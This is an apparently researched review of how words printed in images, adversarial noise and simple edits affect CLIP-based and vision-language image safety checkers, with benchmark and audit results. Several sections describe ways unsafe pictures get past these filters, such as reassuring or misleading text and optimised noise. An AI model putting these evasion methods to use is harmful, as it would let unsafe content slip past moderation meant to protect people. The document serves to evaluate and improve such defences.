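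Even under a policy against offensive text, a detector may not need to flag every picture generated from an offensive prompt. In a user study for the AAAI version, participants labelled 78.67% of these pictures as unsafe, so a detector that agreed with them perfectly would leave about a fifth unflagged. In those pictures, the word may have been too badly drawn or too mild to bother the participants.

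### Reading the words with OCR

The pipeline of OCR and Detoxify found far more of the offensive words than either CLIP-based checker, but Kumar and colleagues argue for several reasons that it isn't enough.

Spelling is the explanation for which the team has the most evidence. Stable Diffusion 3 gets most characters right, with an F1 score of 92.6, yet the pipeline flagged only 76% of its pictures. In some of the team's examples, the extracted text gets a toxicity score below 0.1, although anyone looking at the picture would recognise the insult. People cope with misspellings much better. When the team deliberately misspelt the offensive words in the prompts, participants in the user study still recognised 76.41% of the pictures as unsafe, only about 2 percentage points lower than with correct spelling.

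Context is a harder problem, because OCR passes on only the text, without the scene. None of the text classifiers the team tried flagged "yellow fever", which can mean either a disease or a sexual preference. ToxicBench hardly tests this weakness, because the team kept only words that Detoxify, the pipeline's own text classifier, scored above 0.9. Detoxify was therefore certain to recognise any of these words that the generator drew properly and the OCR software read correctly, so the pipeline's 91% for FLUX is probably better than it would achieve on offensive language in general.

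Kumar and colleagues also object that filters of this kind take time, can be too strict with innocent users and don't protect models that people run on their own computers, where they can remove the filter. The last point is true but applies equally to the Stable Diffusion checker, which *Hate in Plain Sight* switched off while generating its illusions. The published rates for the pipeline, like those for the checkers, cover only offensive words, so they don't show how often it would be too strict and flag a harmless sign.

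These objections all concern using OCR to catch offensive text. Reducing false alarms from a nudity checker is easier, because the software only has to determine whether the writing triggered the checker. When the checker blocks a picture, the operator could cover any detected text and run the checker again. If the picture then passes, a person should review it, because releasing it automatically would create the same loophole as blurring all text. Misspelt words cause no difficulty, since the software has to find the lettering but not read it. If it misses a word entirely, the picture stays blocked, as it would have without this step. None of the studies described here tried this procedure.

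### How many extra false alarms to expect

Because most harmless pictures contain no alarming words, blocking 40% of those that do adds far less than 40 percentage points to an operator's overall false alarm rate. If 1% of harmless pictures contain such a word, the increase is at most 1% × 40% = 0.4 percentage points. Both the 1% and the 40% are assumptions, although 40% is within the range that ToxicBench found for the Stable Diffusion checker.

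The increase is "at most" 0.4 points because the checker would have blocked some of these pictures without the word. In general,

increase = w × (p₁ − p₀)

where w is the share of harmless pictures with an alarming word, p₁ is the block rate for those pictures, and p₀ is the block rate for the same pictures with the word removed. If p₀ is 2%, the increase is 1% × 38%, or 0.38 points. If the pictures were of a kind that the checker often blocks anyway, with a p₀ of 20%, the increase would be only 0.2 points, and half of the blocked pictures with a word in them would have been blocked without it. This is why the missing control matters so much. ToxicBench provides an estimate of p₁ but none of p₀.

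The next table shows the formula's results for a million harmless pictures, assuming that the checker blocks 40% of pictures with an alarming word and 2% of all others, and that p₀ is also 2%. If no picture had an alarming word, there would be 20,000 false alarms.

| Share with an alarming word | False alarms caused by words | All false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 380 | 20,380 |
| 1% | 3,800 | 23,800 |
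| 10% | 38,000 | 58,000 |

The share of pictures with an alarming word probably varies widely between uses. Lin and colleagues found some text in over half of LAION's pictures, but they didn't count offensive words. The share in an image generator's output depends mostly on what users ask for, and it may be tiny on a service for making product photos. It might exceed 10% on a forum where people post memes full of swearing.

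A site-wide average can also hide a large effect on a few users. The Stable Diffusion checker's list includes "sex" and "vagina", words that a sexual health clinic may print on nearly every poster. If the checker blocks 40% of pictures with such words, it could block about 40% of the clinic's posters, even if the site's overall false alarm rate rises by less than half a percentage point.

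## Tests of harmless words on unsafe images

There is much less evidence on whether harmless words help unsafe pictures pass. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a CLIP-based checker on the same unsafe-labelled pictures with and without added harmless words. Hufe and colleagues write that typographic attacks can bypass safety filters, but they mean that the attacks can get vision-language models to answer requests they should refuse, which bypasses a different kind of safeguard.

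The closest test comes from the developers of Espresso, a CLIP-based filter for image generators. They wrote reassuring words on unsafe pictures, derived prompts from those pictures, and used the prompts to generate new ones. They then tested filters only on the new pictures.

### How Espresso weighs two concepts

Espresso uses CLIP ViT-L/14, like the Stable Diffusion checker, but it compares each picture with both an unacceptable concept and an acceptable one. The pairs are nudity and "clean", violence and "peaceful", disturbing and "pleasing", and hateful and "loving". The developers tried several acceptable words for each pair and kept the one that worked best. They rejected "clothed" because it made the filter block acceptable pictures with very little bare skin.

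Let s₁ be the picture's cosine similarity to the unacceptable concept and s₂ its similarity to the acceptable one. Espresso turns them into a probability that the picture is unacceptable:

p = exp(100 s₁) / [exp(100 s₁) + exp(100 s₂)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−100(s₁ − s₂)))

The checker blocks the picture if p is above a threshold. The value of p depends only on the difference between the two similarities, and the factor of 100 means that small differences change it substantially. If the similarity to the unacceptable concept is higher by 0.02, the exponent is −2 and p is 0.88. If it is lower by 0.02, p is 0.12.

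The developers expect this rule to be harder to evade than the Stable Diffusion checker's. As with Q16, diluting a picture isn't enough, because a change helps only if it moves the embedding from the unacceptable concept towards the acceptable one. But adding the word "clean" moves it in that direction. If the word raises a picture's similarity to "clean" by 0.04 and leaves its similarity to nudity unchanged, nudity's lead of 0.02 becomes a deficit of 0.02, and p falls from 0.88 to 0.12.

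Espresso's rule resembles the test in *SCAM* much more than the Stable Diffusion checker's rule does. In that test, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 classified about 73% of the photographs by the printed word instead of the object. Espresso might do better because its developers fine-tuned it to separate the unacceptable concept from the acceptable one, but they used only ten prompts for each concept and one generated picture per prompt.

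They also prove that a decision can't change if the picture's embedding moves by less than a certain distance. As a share of the embedding's length, that distance is

2m / (100 + 2m)

where m is the gap between p and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, m can't exceed 0.5, so the guarantee covers movements of at most about 1%, or a turn of roughly half a degree. The word in the earlier worked example turned the embedding by 22 degrees. That figure rested on an assumed weight, but even a far weaker word would probably fall outside the guarantee. The developers themselves call the bound loose, so a larger movement need not change the decision.

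### The typographic test

The developers wrote the acceptable word along the bottom of unsafe pictures. Software then searched for a text prompt to match each altered picture, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated a new picture from that prompt. Espresso and the MultiHeaded classifier classified the new pictures. This indirect test suits a filter inside an image generator, because users can type prompts but can't write on the output before the filter checks it.

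The published comparison is between these results and the miss rates for pictures generated from ordinary unsafe prompts. A second comparison is more informative. The developers also ran the prompt search without adding a word, so the middle column below is the closest thing to a control:

| Filter and content | Ordinary prompts | Prompt search, no word | Prompt search, acceptable word |
|---|---|---|---|
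| Espresso, nudity | 14% | 16% | 15% |
| Espresso, violence | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| Espresso, disturbing | 53% | 14% | 39% |
| Espresso, hateful | 42% | 20% | 37% |
| MultiHeaded, nudity | 39% | 65% | 55% |
| MultiHeaded, violence | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| MultiHeaded, disturbing | 89% | 89% | 39% |
| MultiHeaded, hateful | 100% | 100% | 48% |

The table does not show that acceptable words reliably cause misses, which would make the last column the highest. Compared with ordinary prompts, the miss rate in that column rises in four rows and falls in the other four. The largest rise is 16 percentage points, for the MultiHeaded classifier on nudity, but the prompt search alone raised that rate by 26 points.

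Compared with the middle column, the word seems to have opposite effects on the two filters. Espresso's misses rise by 25 points for disturbing content and 17 for hateful content, while the MultiHeaded classifier's fall by about 50 in both categories. The filters' decision rules don't fully explain this difference. Espresso stores "pleasing" and "loving" as acceptable concepts and the MultiHeaded classifier doesn't, which would explain why the word has no special effect on the MultiHeaded classifier, but not why it makes that classifier so much stricter or why "clean" and "peaceful" barely affected Espresso.

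The MultiHeaded classifier is poorly suited to this test because it already misses at least 89% of ordinary pictures in three of the four categories, so its miss rate there has little room to rise. The developers left out the Stable Diffusion checker because the MultiHeaded classifier outperforms it, so the most widely studied checker has no result even in this indirect test.

### What the filters were judging

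The word was on the first picture, but the filters checked only the second. The second picture may not have contained any lettering, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 would probably have garbled any it drew. The second picture may also have been less unsafe than the first. If the word "clean" in the first picture led to a tamer prompt, the generator may have drawn a tamer scene, which a filter would have been right to pass.

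Espresso's developers provide evidence that much of a picture is lost when it is converted to a prompt and generated again. In a separate experiment, they added faint noise that made unsafe pictures pass Espresso, then derived prompts from these pictures and generated new ones. The new pictures looked very different and no longer evaded the filter. The developers attribute this to the prompt search, which captures a picture only approximately, and to the generator, which removes noise as it produces an image. Large letters might survive better than faint noise, but a short prompt would still lose much of the picture.

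Their tests of other defences suggest that the scenes changed too. They used the same typographic method on seven defences that try to stop a generator from producing unwanted content, and used a separate copy of CLIP to estimate how likely each result was to show that content. For nudity, the average estimate across the seven fell from 0.73 with ordinary prompts to 0.48 with typographic ones, and it fell for every defence. For violence, the average stayed at 0.70. This fits the MultiHeaded classifier's results fairly well, since its misses rose for nudity and hardly changed for violence. Its extra misses on nudity may therefore come partly from less explicit pictures. Espresso's nudity result fits less well, because less explicit pictures should have raised its miss rate too.

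The comparison between the two filters can still help someone choose one for an image generator. Espresso missed less than the MultiHeaded classifier in three of the four categories and tied in the fourth. But the table doesn't show how many unsafe uploads would pass with a harmless word on them, or even whether any would.

For the Stable Diffusion checker, the main evidence for such misses is still Rando and colleagues' finding that unrelated content can dilute an unsafe signal. One remedy they suggest is to divide a picture into its components and check each separately. That should also limit a word's effect, because lettering at the bottom of a picture would no longer share an embedding with the explicit part.

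### Tests with other inputs or other changes

*Not Just Text* (2024) also tested the checker on generated images. It gave four image generators input pictures with a word on them and ran the Stable Diffusion checker on the output. The checker flagged 16.6% of the results on average when the word was "naked" and 1.9% when it was "hat". The word "naked" probably led the generators to draw more nudity, so the higher rate is weak evidence of how the checker responds to lettering. The paper did not test whether a harmless word could hide unsafe content.

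Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, tested reassuring words on harmful videos, but the words were spoken. They added a sentence that described the video as safe and told the model what to answer. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that processes video and sound and replies in text, then labelled 8.0% of the videos harmful, down from 26.2%. Three reassuring keywords without the instruction lowered the rate only to 20.4%. A large part of the effect may therefore come from the model following an instruction. A CLIP-based checker can't follow instructions because it only computes a score.

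Two of their controls are worth copying. When they played the same sentence over harmless videos, the model also labelled fewer of those as harmful, so the speech had shifted its answers in general, not only for harmful videos. In a separate test, in which the model chose tasks for a robot, they added an irrelevant remark about the lights being on. The model chose the right task in 180 of 200 trials, the same number as without the remark, whereas misleading speech reduced this to 150.

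*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested moderation services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI on the same unsafe pictures before and after seven simple changes to colours or pixels. On a sample of 1,000 pornographic pictures, three fixed colour changes reversed between 0.8% and 44% of the decisions to block, depending on the change and the service. None of the seven changes added words, and none of the three companies describes its service as built on CLIP. But the results show that a checker can be sensitive to changes that leave a picture's content clearly recognisable, so a test of words needs to separate the effect of the word from the effect of altering the picture at all.

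### The missing experiment

A direct test would need four versions of each unsafe picture: one without text, one with a blank box, one with a neutral word in the box and one with a safe-sounding word. The box should have the same size and position each time and leave the unsafe content visible. Every checker would then score all four versions.

Each step from one version to the next isolates a different cause. Adding the blank box shows what covering part of the picture does. Going from the box to a neutral word such as "table" shows the effect of lettering that has nothing to do with safety. Replacing "table" with "clean" or "peaceful" shows whether the meaning of the word matters. The checkers' rules lead to different predictions for the last two steps:

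| Checker | From blank box to neutral word | From neutral to safe-sounding word |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Unsafe scores fall | Little further change |
| Espresso | Little change | Moves towards acceptable |
| Q16 | Little change on average | Probably moves towards acceptable |
| LAION NSFW detector, MultiHeaded | Could go either way | Could go either way |

Q16 has its own row because its two text embeddings are learned, so nobody can tell by inspecting them which printed word is closest to the positive one. If the Stable Diffusion checker responded much more to "clean" than to "table", dilution alone could not explain the result.

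The test should include several words of each kind, since one word may have odd associations in CLIP. It should also include short phrases. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) used only single words and warns that longer texts may behave differently.

Scores are more useful than decisions alone because the number of misses depends on how far above the threshold the test pictures score. An operator with a higher threshold or less explicit pictures could use the scores to work out its own miss rate.

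The decisions need to be compared picture by picture. Say a checker blocks 700 of 1,000 unsafe pictures with the blank box and 650 with the neutral word. The word may have let 80 pictures through and caused the checker to block 30 others that it had passed before. McNemar's test, the usual method for such pairs, looks only at the 110 pictures whose result changed:

(80 − 30)² / (80 + 30) ≈ 22.7

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.8 only about one time in twenty, so this would be strong evidence that the word matters. If none of the 700 blocked pictures got through, the true rate of such misses would probably be below 0.4% for pictures and words like those in the test.

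It is less obvious which pictures to count as unsafe. Alecci and colleagues ignored the labels in their datasets and started with the pictures each service initially blocked, partly because earlier work had found doubtful labels in *UnsafeBench*. This separates sensitivity to changes from ordinary inaccuracy. But if a service first blocked a safe picture, letting it through after a word is added corrects a mistake. To count misses, the test needs pictures that the checker initially blocks and that people agree are unsafe under a stated policy. People should also check the edited versions, in case the box hides what made a picture unsafe.

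Tests should also include harmless pictures in the same four versions. If a word lowers the scores of safe and unsafe pictures equally, an operator could compensate with a stricter threshold for pictures with text. If it lowers only the scores of unsafe pictures, the two groups' scores overlap more and no threshold can fully compensate.

*UnsafeBench* has 10,146 usable pictures, both safe and unsafe, so four versions of each would make about 40,600. At the speed LAION reported for its own collection, a single high-end graphics processor could compute the embeddings in two or three minutes, and all checkers that use the same unmodified encoder could share them. Preparing the pictures and checking the labels would take far longer. Researchers could publish the average changes for each type of word but withhold the most effective individual words, which would answer the question without giving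 uploaders a list to try.

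## Benchmarks and deployed systems

No study seems to have run the four-version experiment, but several teams have measured how often safety checkers are wrong overall. Some used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled pictures, and others audited commercial products. An operator can use the results to choose between checkers, but they don't show how many of the errors come from words.

### Overall accuracy in UnsafeBench

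UnsafeBench, which Qu and colleagues presented at the CCS security conference in 2025, tests all four main CLIP-based checkers. It also tests NudeNet and three vision-language models (VLMs), which take a picture and a written instruction and reply in text. The team collected pictures by searching LAION-5B and Lexica, an online gallery of AI-generated images, for 158 unsafe keywords. They labelled 6,098 of the results safe and 4,048 unsafe.

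The team measured accuracy with F1, a score that runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2C / (2C + M + A)

C is the number of unsafe pictures that the checker blocks, M the number of misses and A the number of false alarms. F1 is also the harmonic mean of precision, the share of blocked pictures that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe pictures that the checker blocks. These are the scores for sexual content:

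| Checker | Web pictures | AI-generated pictures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.757 |
| LAION NSFW detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.738 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.624 |
| LLaVA (VLM) | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.780 |
| InstructBLIP (VLM) | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.777 |
| GPT-4V (VLM) | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.847 |

Q16 has no score because the team judged that it doesn't cover sexual content. GPT-4V scored highest, but it dates from 2023, so its score is a poor guide to how well the VLMs of 2026 would do.

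The MultiHeaded classifier was trained on generated pictures and the LAION detector on web pictures, and each did better on the kind it was trained on. Qu and colleagues think mismatches between training and test pictures explain much of the difference between the two columns. Such mismatches can't explain all of it, because the Stable Diffusion checker has no training pictures of its own and its score also fell on generated images.

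Misses and false alarms enter the F1 formula in the same way, so a lenient checker and a strict one can get the same score. On a test with 100 unsafe pictures, a checker that misses 35 and raises no false alarms gets an F1 of 0.79, and so does one that misses only one but wrongly blocks 53 safe pictures. Harmless words in an image would add misses and alarming words would add false alarms, and the Stable Diffusion checker's F1 of 0.785 could include many of either.

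Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe ones. GPT-4V missed 14.4% of the hateful images but wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe ones.

F1 also depends on how common unsafe pictures are. A checker that catches 80% of them and wrongly blocks 10% of safe pictures has an F1 of 0.82 if 40% of the pictures are unsafe, as in UnsafeBench overall. On a site where 1% are unsafe, the same checker has an F1 of 0.14 because false alarms greatly outnumber correct blocks. Operators therefore can't expect a checker's benchmark F1 to hold on their own sites.

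Benchmark results also depend on the labels. *ShieldGemma 2* relabelled part of UnsafeBench under Google's own policies, and the number of images labelled unsafe fell sharply. For violence and dangerous content, so few remained that the paper reported how many safe images each model passed instead of F1.

### Tests of style, layout and noise

To find causes of error, Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified pictures by their CLIP embeddings and noticed that many of the generated ones were artworks or grids of small images. To test whether style and layout caused the errors, they took 40 realistic web pictures that the checkers had classified correctly, redrew each as an oil painting at six strengths, and rearranged each into grids of three sizes. After they discarded pictures whose content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variants remained. The LAION detector, NudeNet and Q16 generally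 made more mistakes as the style got stronger and the grids got finer.

This test is small, but its design is suited to finding a cause. The team could have added words to the same pictures in the same way but did not do so.

The larger robustness test changed pixels instead. It took three random samples of 500 pictures that a checker had classified correctly, then added noise that changed each pixel by at most about 1% of its range. Random noise had almost no effect on the CLIP-based checkers, but noise calculated to do as much damage as possible greatly reduced their accuracy. On web pictures, the strongest method made the Stable Diffusion checker misclassify every picture, while LLaVA still got 71% right under the same kind of attack.

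Neither result can replace a test with words in the image, and the same is true of the noise tests of changed encoders. The random noise test shows only that a checker's decision can stay the same after a small, meaningless change.

The choice of pictures also limits what UnsafeBench can show about words. Annotators excluded 2,786 pictures that they couldn't label safe or unsafe, including blurry ones and ones with unidentifiable text. This removed 29% of the generated pictures and 13% of the web pictures. The published counts don't show how many were excluded because of their text, but the benchmark probably contains less garbled lettering than a real image generator produces. Pictures with legible words remain but aren't tagged, so a researcher who wanted to compare errors on pictures with and without writing would first have to run a text detector over all 10,146.

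### Where CLIP-based checkers are still in use

In 2026 a developer can still easily get a CLIP-based checker. NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's data-preparation software, includes a scorer that downloads its weights from LAION's repository. NVIDIA's guide *NSFW Classifier* recommends running the scorer straight after computing the embeddings, which avoids writing them to disk and reading them back. Bumblebee and Hugging Face's software for image generators both contain code for the Stable Diffusion checker. There seem to be no public figures on how many people run these tools.

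Hosting services come closer to documented use. Replicate, which runs AI models for customers, turns on a safety checker for everyone who uses the image generators SDXL and Flux, or models derived from them, through its website. Customers who use the API can turn it off and use another one. Replicate's *Safety checking*, as of January 2025, says the checker sometimes blocks safe images. Replicate doesn't specify which checker it uses or whether it relies on CLIP. It may well not be the Stable Diffusion checker, because Replicate says its checker prevents both violence and nudity, and the Stable Diffusion checker doesn't screen for violence.

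The use of these checkers is most clearly documented in research. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), which describes a way of making CLIP respond less to unsafe content, used Q16 and NudeNet to judge generated pictures, three for each of about 11,000 prompts. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), a study of prompts that provoke unsafe images, used Q16, NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion checker. Qu and colleagues report that LAION also ran Q16 and its own detector over its datasets. Anyone who filters those datasets by the resulting tags is relying on years-old output from CLIP-based checkers.

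Researchers often combine Q16 with a nudity detector because each covers content that the other doesn't. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of prompts for image generators, found that an NSFW detector detected pornography very well but violence poorly. Researchers commonly count an image as unsafe if either checker flags it. In UnsafeBench, this rule had an F1 of 0.665 with Q16 and NudeNet on the categories the pair covers.

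When a CLIP-based checker and NudeNet are used together and either can flag an image, an alarming word only has to trigger one of them, while a harmless word has to get an unsafe picture past both. The same is true of the 17 concepts in the Stable Diffusion checker, where matching any one is enough to flag an image. NudeNet doesn't use CLIP, so words probably affect it less.

### Moderation by vision-language models

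Many newer checkers are VLMs. Instead of comparing an embedding with stored concepts, they get the picture together with a written policy and answer whether the picture violates it. ShieldGemma 2, a relatively small model with 4 billion parameters, turns its answer into a score:

score = (exp(y/T) + α) / (exp(y/T) + exp(n/T) + 2α)

Here y and n are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives the answers "Yes" and "No", while T and α are constants that the developer sets. With T = 1 and α = 0, a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2 produces a score of 0.75. The operator still chooses a threshold for this score, so a word in the image can push a borderline picture across it.

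With a VLM, the operator can write down what counts as unsafe. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested VLMs with the moderation rules of the social network Bluesky. The prompt defines pornography by imagery, such as sexual activity and full-frontal nudity, and has separate labels for intolerance and for rude content, which includes crude language. Under these definitions, the coffee mug with a sexual slur could count as rude or intolerant but shouldn't count as pornography, a distinction the Stable Diffusion checker can't make.

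*SafeVision* (2025), which describes a VLM built for moderation, includes a similar example with a nude artwork. One instruction tells the model to treat nude art as adult content, another to treat it as normal, and the model can follow either without retraining. The wording of the policy can greatly affect measured accuracy. On Google's test pictures, the F1 of LlavaGuard, an older moderation model, rose from 0.63 to 0.80 for sexual content when Google's policy replaced its original one.

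A VLM can also consider the words and the scene together. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) repeats the well-known example of the sentence "love the way you smell today", which is harmless on most pictures but an insult on a picture of a skunk. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) prompts the model to describe the scene, report the overlaid text, explain what the text implies in that scene and then give a verdict. During training, the prompt also includes the OCR output for the text, but during evaluation the model has to read the words itself.

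Some evidence suggests that considering both the image and the text helps. On Hateful Memes, a dataset from Meta, *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.80 for a model that reasons about the two together. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes. The best model given only the image or only the text reached 0.53. Some of that gap probably comes from other differences between the models, because the single-input ones were ordinary classifiers without step-by-step reasoning.

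VLMs may also cope better with unfamiliar pictures. Qu and colleagues used pictures from UnsafeBench to train small classifiers on top of CLIP and to fine-tune LLaVA. On held-out UnsafeBench pictures, CLIP did slightly better, with an F1 of 0.859 against LLaVA's 0.844. On five other datasets, CLIP's average F1 fell to 0.752, while LLaVA's was 0.836. LLaVA itself has a CLIP image encoder, so switching to a VLM doesn't necessarily remove CLIP from the system.

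### Misleading words in vision-language models

Newer models resist simple typographic attacks far better than CLIP does. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, asked four VLMs questions about pictures with misleading words. SCAM supplied the sticky notes, SceneTAP supplied text planned to fit naturally into the scene, and in the third set, SELF, a VLM had chosen the misleading text for each picture. These are the shares of correct answers:

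| Model | SCAM, printed | SCAM, handwritten | SceneTAP | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.2% | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 86.8% | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 67.6% | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |

GPT-4.1-mini has practically solved the sticky-note test, while OpenAI's CLIP model ViT-L/14 got most of the same photographs wrong. But accuracy in the last column is only 4.5%. Those questions may be harder even without added words, but that can hardly explain such a low score. A model that ignores a random word on a sticky note can still be misled by text tailored to the picture.

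Lu and colleagues also tested which features of the text mislead the models. On 600 pictures, two of the models answered 57% of questions correctly with the misleading words present and 89% without them. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the words, or changing their font or contrast, raised accuracy to only 65% on average. Removing the words or replacing them with a neutral word or nonsense raised it to 87%. The meaning of the words therefore caused most of the drop in accuracy, and unrelated text had little effect.

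In a further test, words relevant to the question mattered most. If this carries over to moderation, a VLM checking a picture for nudity should be mostly unaffected by the word "landscape" but might be affected by "clean" or "nude". The Stable Diffusion checker should be much more sensitive to "landscape", because any unrelated content can lower its score. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction on either kind of checker.

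The defence that Lu and colleagues propose uses the same finding. It makes two copies of the picture and replaces any text that might affect the answer with irrelevant words, different in each copy. If the model gives the same new answer for both copies, the defence accepts that answer. The method corrected between 68% and 75% of the errors that the misleading words had caused. It could fail badly on a site that bans hate speech. If a picture showed a slur on a mug, both copies would show harmless words instead. The model should then call both copies safe, and that answer would replace its original, correct decision to flag the slur.

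Results with video are consistent with those in the table. Chen and Ghadiyaram put misleading text on screen while models answered questions about what the video showed. When asked to name an object, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the suggested wrong answer in 1.5% of cases and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 2.6%. On WorldSense, a benchmark of more complex multiple-choice questions, the rates were 41% and 57%. Without misleading content, the two models chose those same wrong options only about 10% of the time. Deciding whether a scene is harmful in context may be closer to the harder questions than to naming an object, which would make moderation more vulnerable to misleading text, but this is a guess.

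There is less direct evidence from moderation, and most of it concerns hateful memes. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu and colleagues found that VLMs were more effective than traditional classifiers on pictures that openly display hateful messages. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined the explanations VLMs gave for their verdicts on memes and lists over-sensitivity to keywords among the recurring errors. This is the VLM equivalent of a false alarm caused by an alarming word, though the list doesn't show how common each error is.

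*FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 memes in ten versions each, changing only the group that the meme is about. Models that did well on standard meme datasets performed almost at random on these, with a macro-F1 of about 0.46 without extra training. Their earlier high scores must have depended partly on shortcuts specific to those datasets. Reacting to certain words could be one such shortcut, but the design can't confirm this because the structure of image and text stays the same across the ten versions.

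Hateful Memes is better suited to the question because it pairs hateful memes with harmless variants, made by changing either the image or the text. When only the text differs, any change in a model's verdict must come from the words. But the correct verdict changes too, so the model should react to them. A test of misleading words needs pairs in which the words change and the correct verdict stays the same.

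### Audits of moderation products

Benchmark results for a research model may not apply to a product, which can have its own policy, thresholds and image processing. Audits avoid this problem by testing the product itself. In October 2026, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, published an audit of OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma. They had a language model turn news captions into harmful prompts and gave these to five image generators. Eight people then labelled 1,500 of the pictures, with at least four votes on each. Each cell gives precision followed by recall:

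| Product | Sexual content | Violence | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98.2% / 30.4% | 93.4% / 68.6% | 3.5% / 4.3% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 64.7% / 70.7% | 93.7% / 63.4% | 100% / 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10.0% / 20.1% | 59.3% / 37.2% | 22.4% / 56.0% |

When OpenAI's service flagged a picture as sexual, it was nearly always right, but it missed about 70% of the sexual pictures. The threshold of 0.5 seems to be the main reason. The service scores a random sexual picture higher than a random non-sexual one about 92% of the time, so a lower threshold would catch many more. For hate speech the same figure is 49%, no better than chance, so changing the threshold would not help.

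ShieldGemma's results for sexual content are surprising because Google reported an F1 of 0.89 for ShieldGemma 2 on its own test pictures, while the audit's figures work out to 0.13. The audit doesn't explain why the failures happen, but it is a good reason not to rely on a developer's own benchmark.

Hate speech is the category where words matter most. The instructions for the harmful prompts asked for images such as swastikas, burning crosses and slurs written in the picture. Alecci and colleagues point out that OpenAI documents its hate and harassment categories as working only on text input, so its service's very low recall on these pictures isn't evidence that it misread the slurs. ShieldGemma has no hate category. Giakoumoglou and colleagues therefore counted a picture as flagged if a product flagged it under any of its other categories. A site that relies on OpenAI's service alone would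 still let nearly all such pictures through.

In their audit, Giakoumoglou and colleagues also noticed misspelt words, distorted characters and odd orientations among the harmful pictures that every product missed. They suggest that these may have kept the products from recognising part of the meaning. They base this on a few examples, and didn't count the pictures with writing or report recall for them separately.

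In the July 2026 audit by Alecci and colleagues, simple edits changed some decisions, but none of the edits added words. Both teams could extend their work to words fairly easily. To test whether bad lettering hides slurs from a product, someone could redraw each misspelt slur in clean type and resubmit the otherwise unchanged picture. If the product flags the clean version, the distortion was hiding the slur. If it still passes the picture, it either ignores the writing or doesn't treat it as a violation, and better spelling by image generators won't help it.
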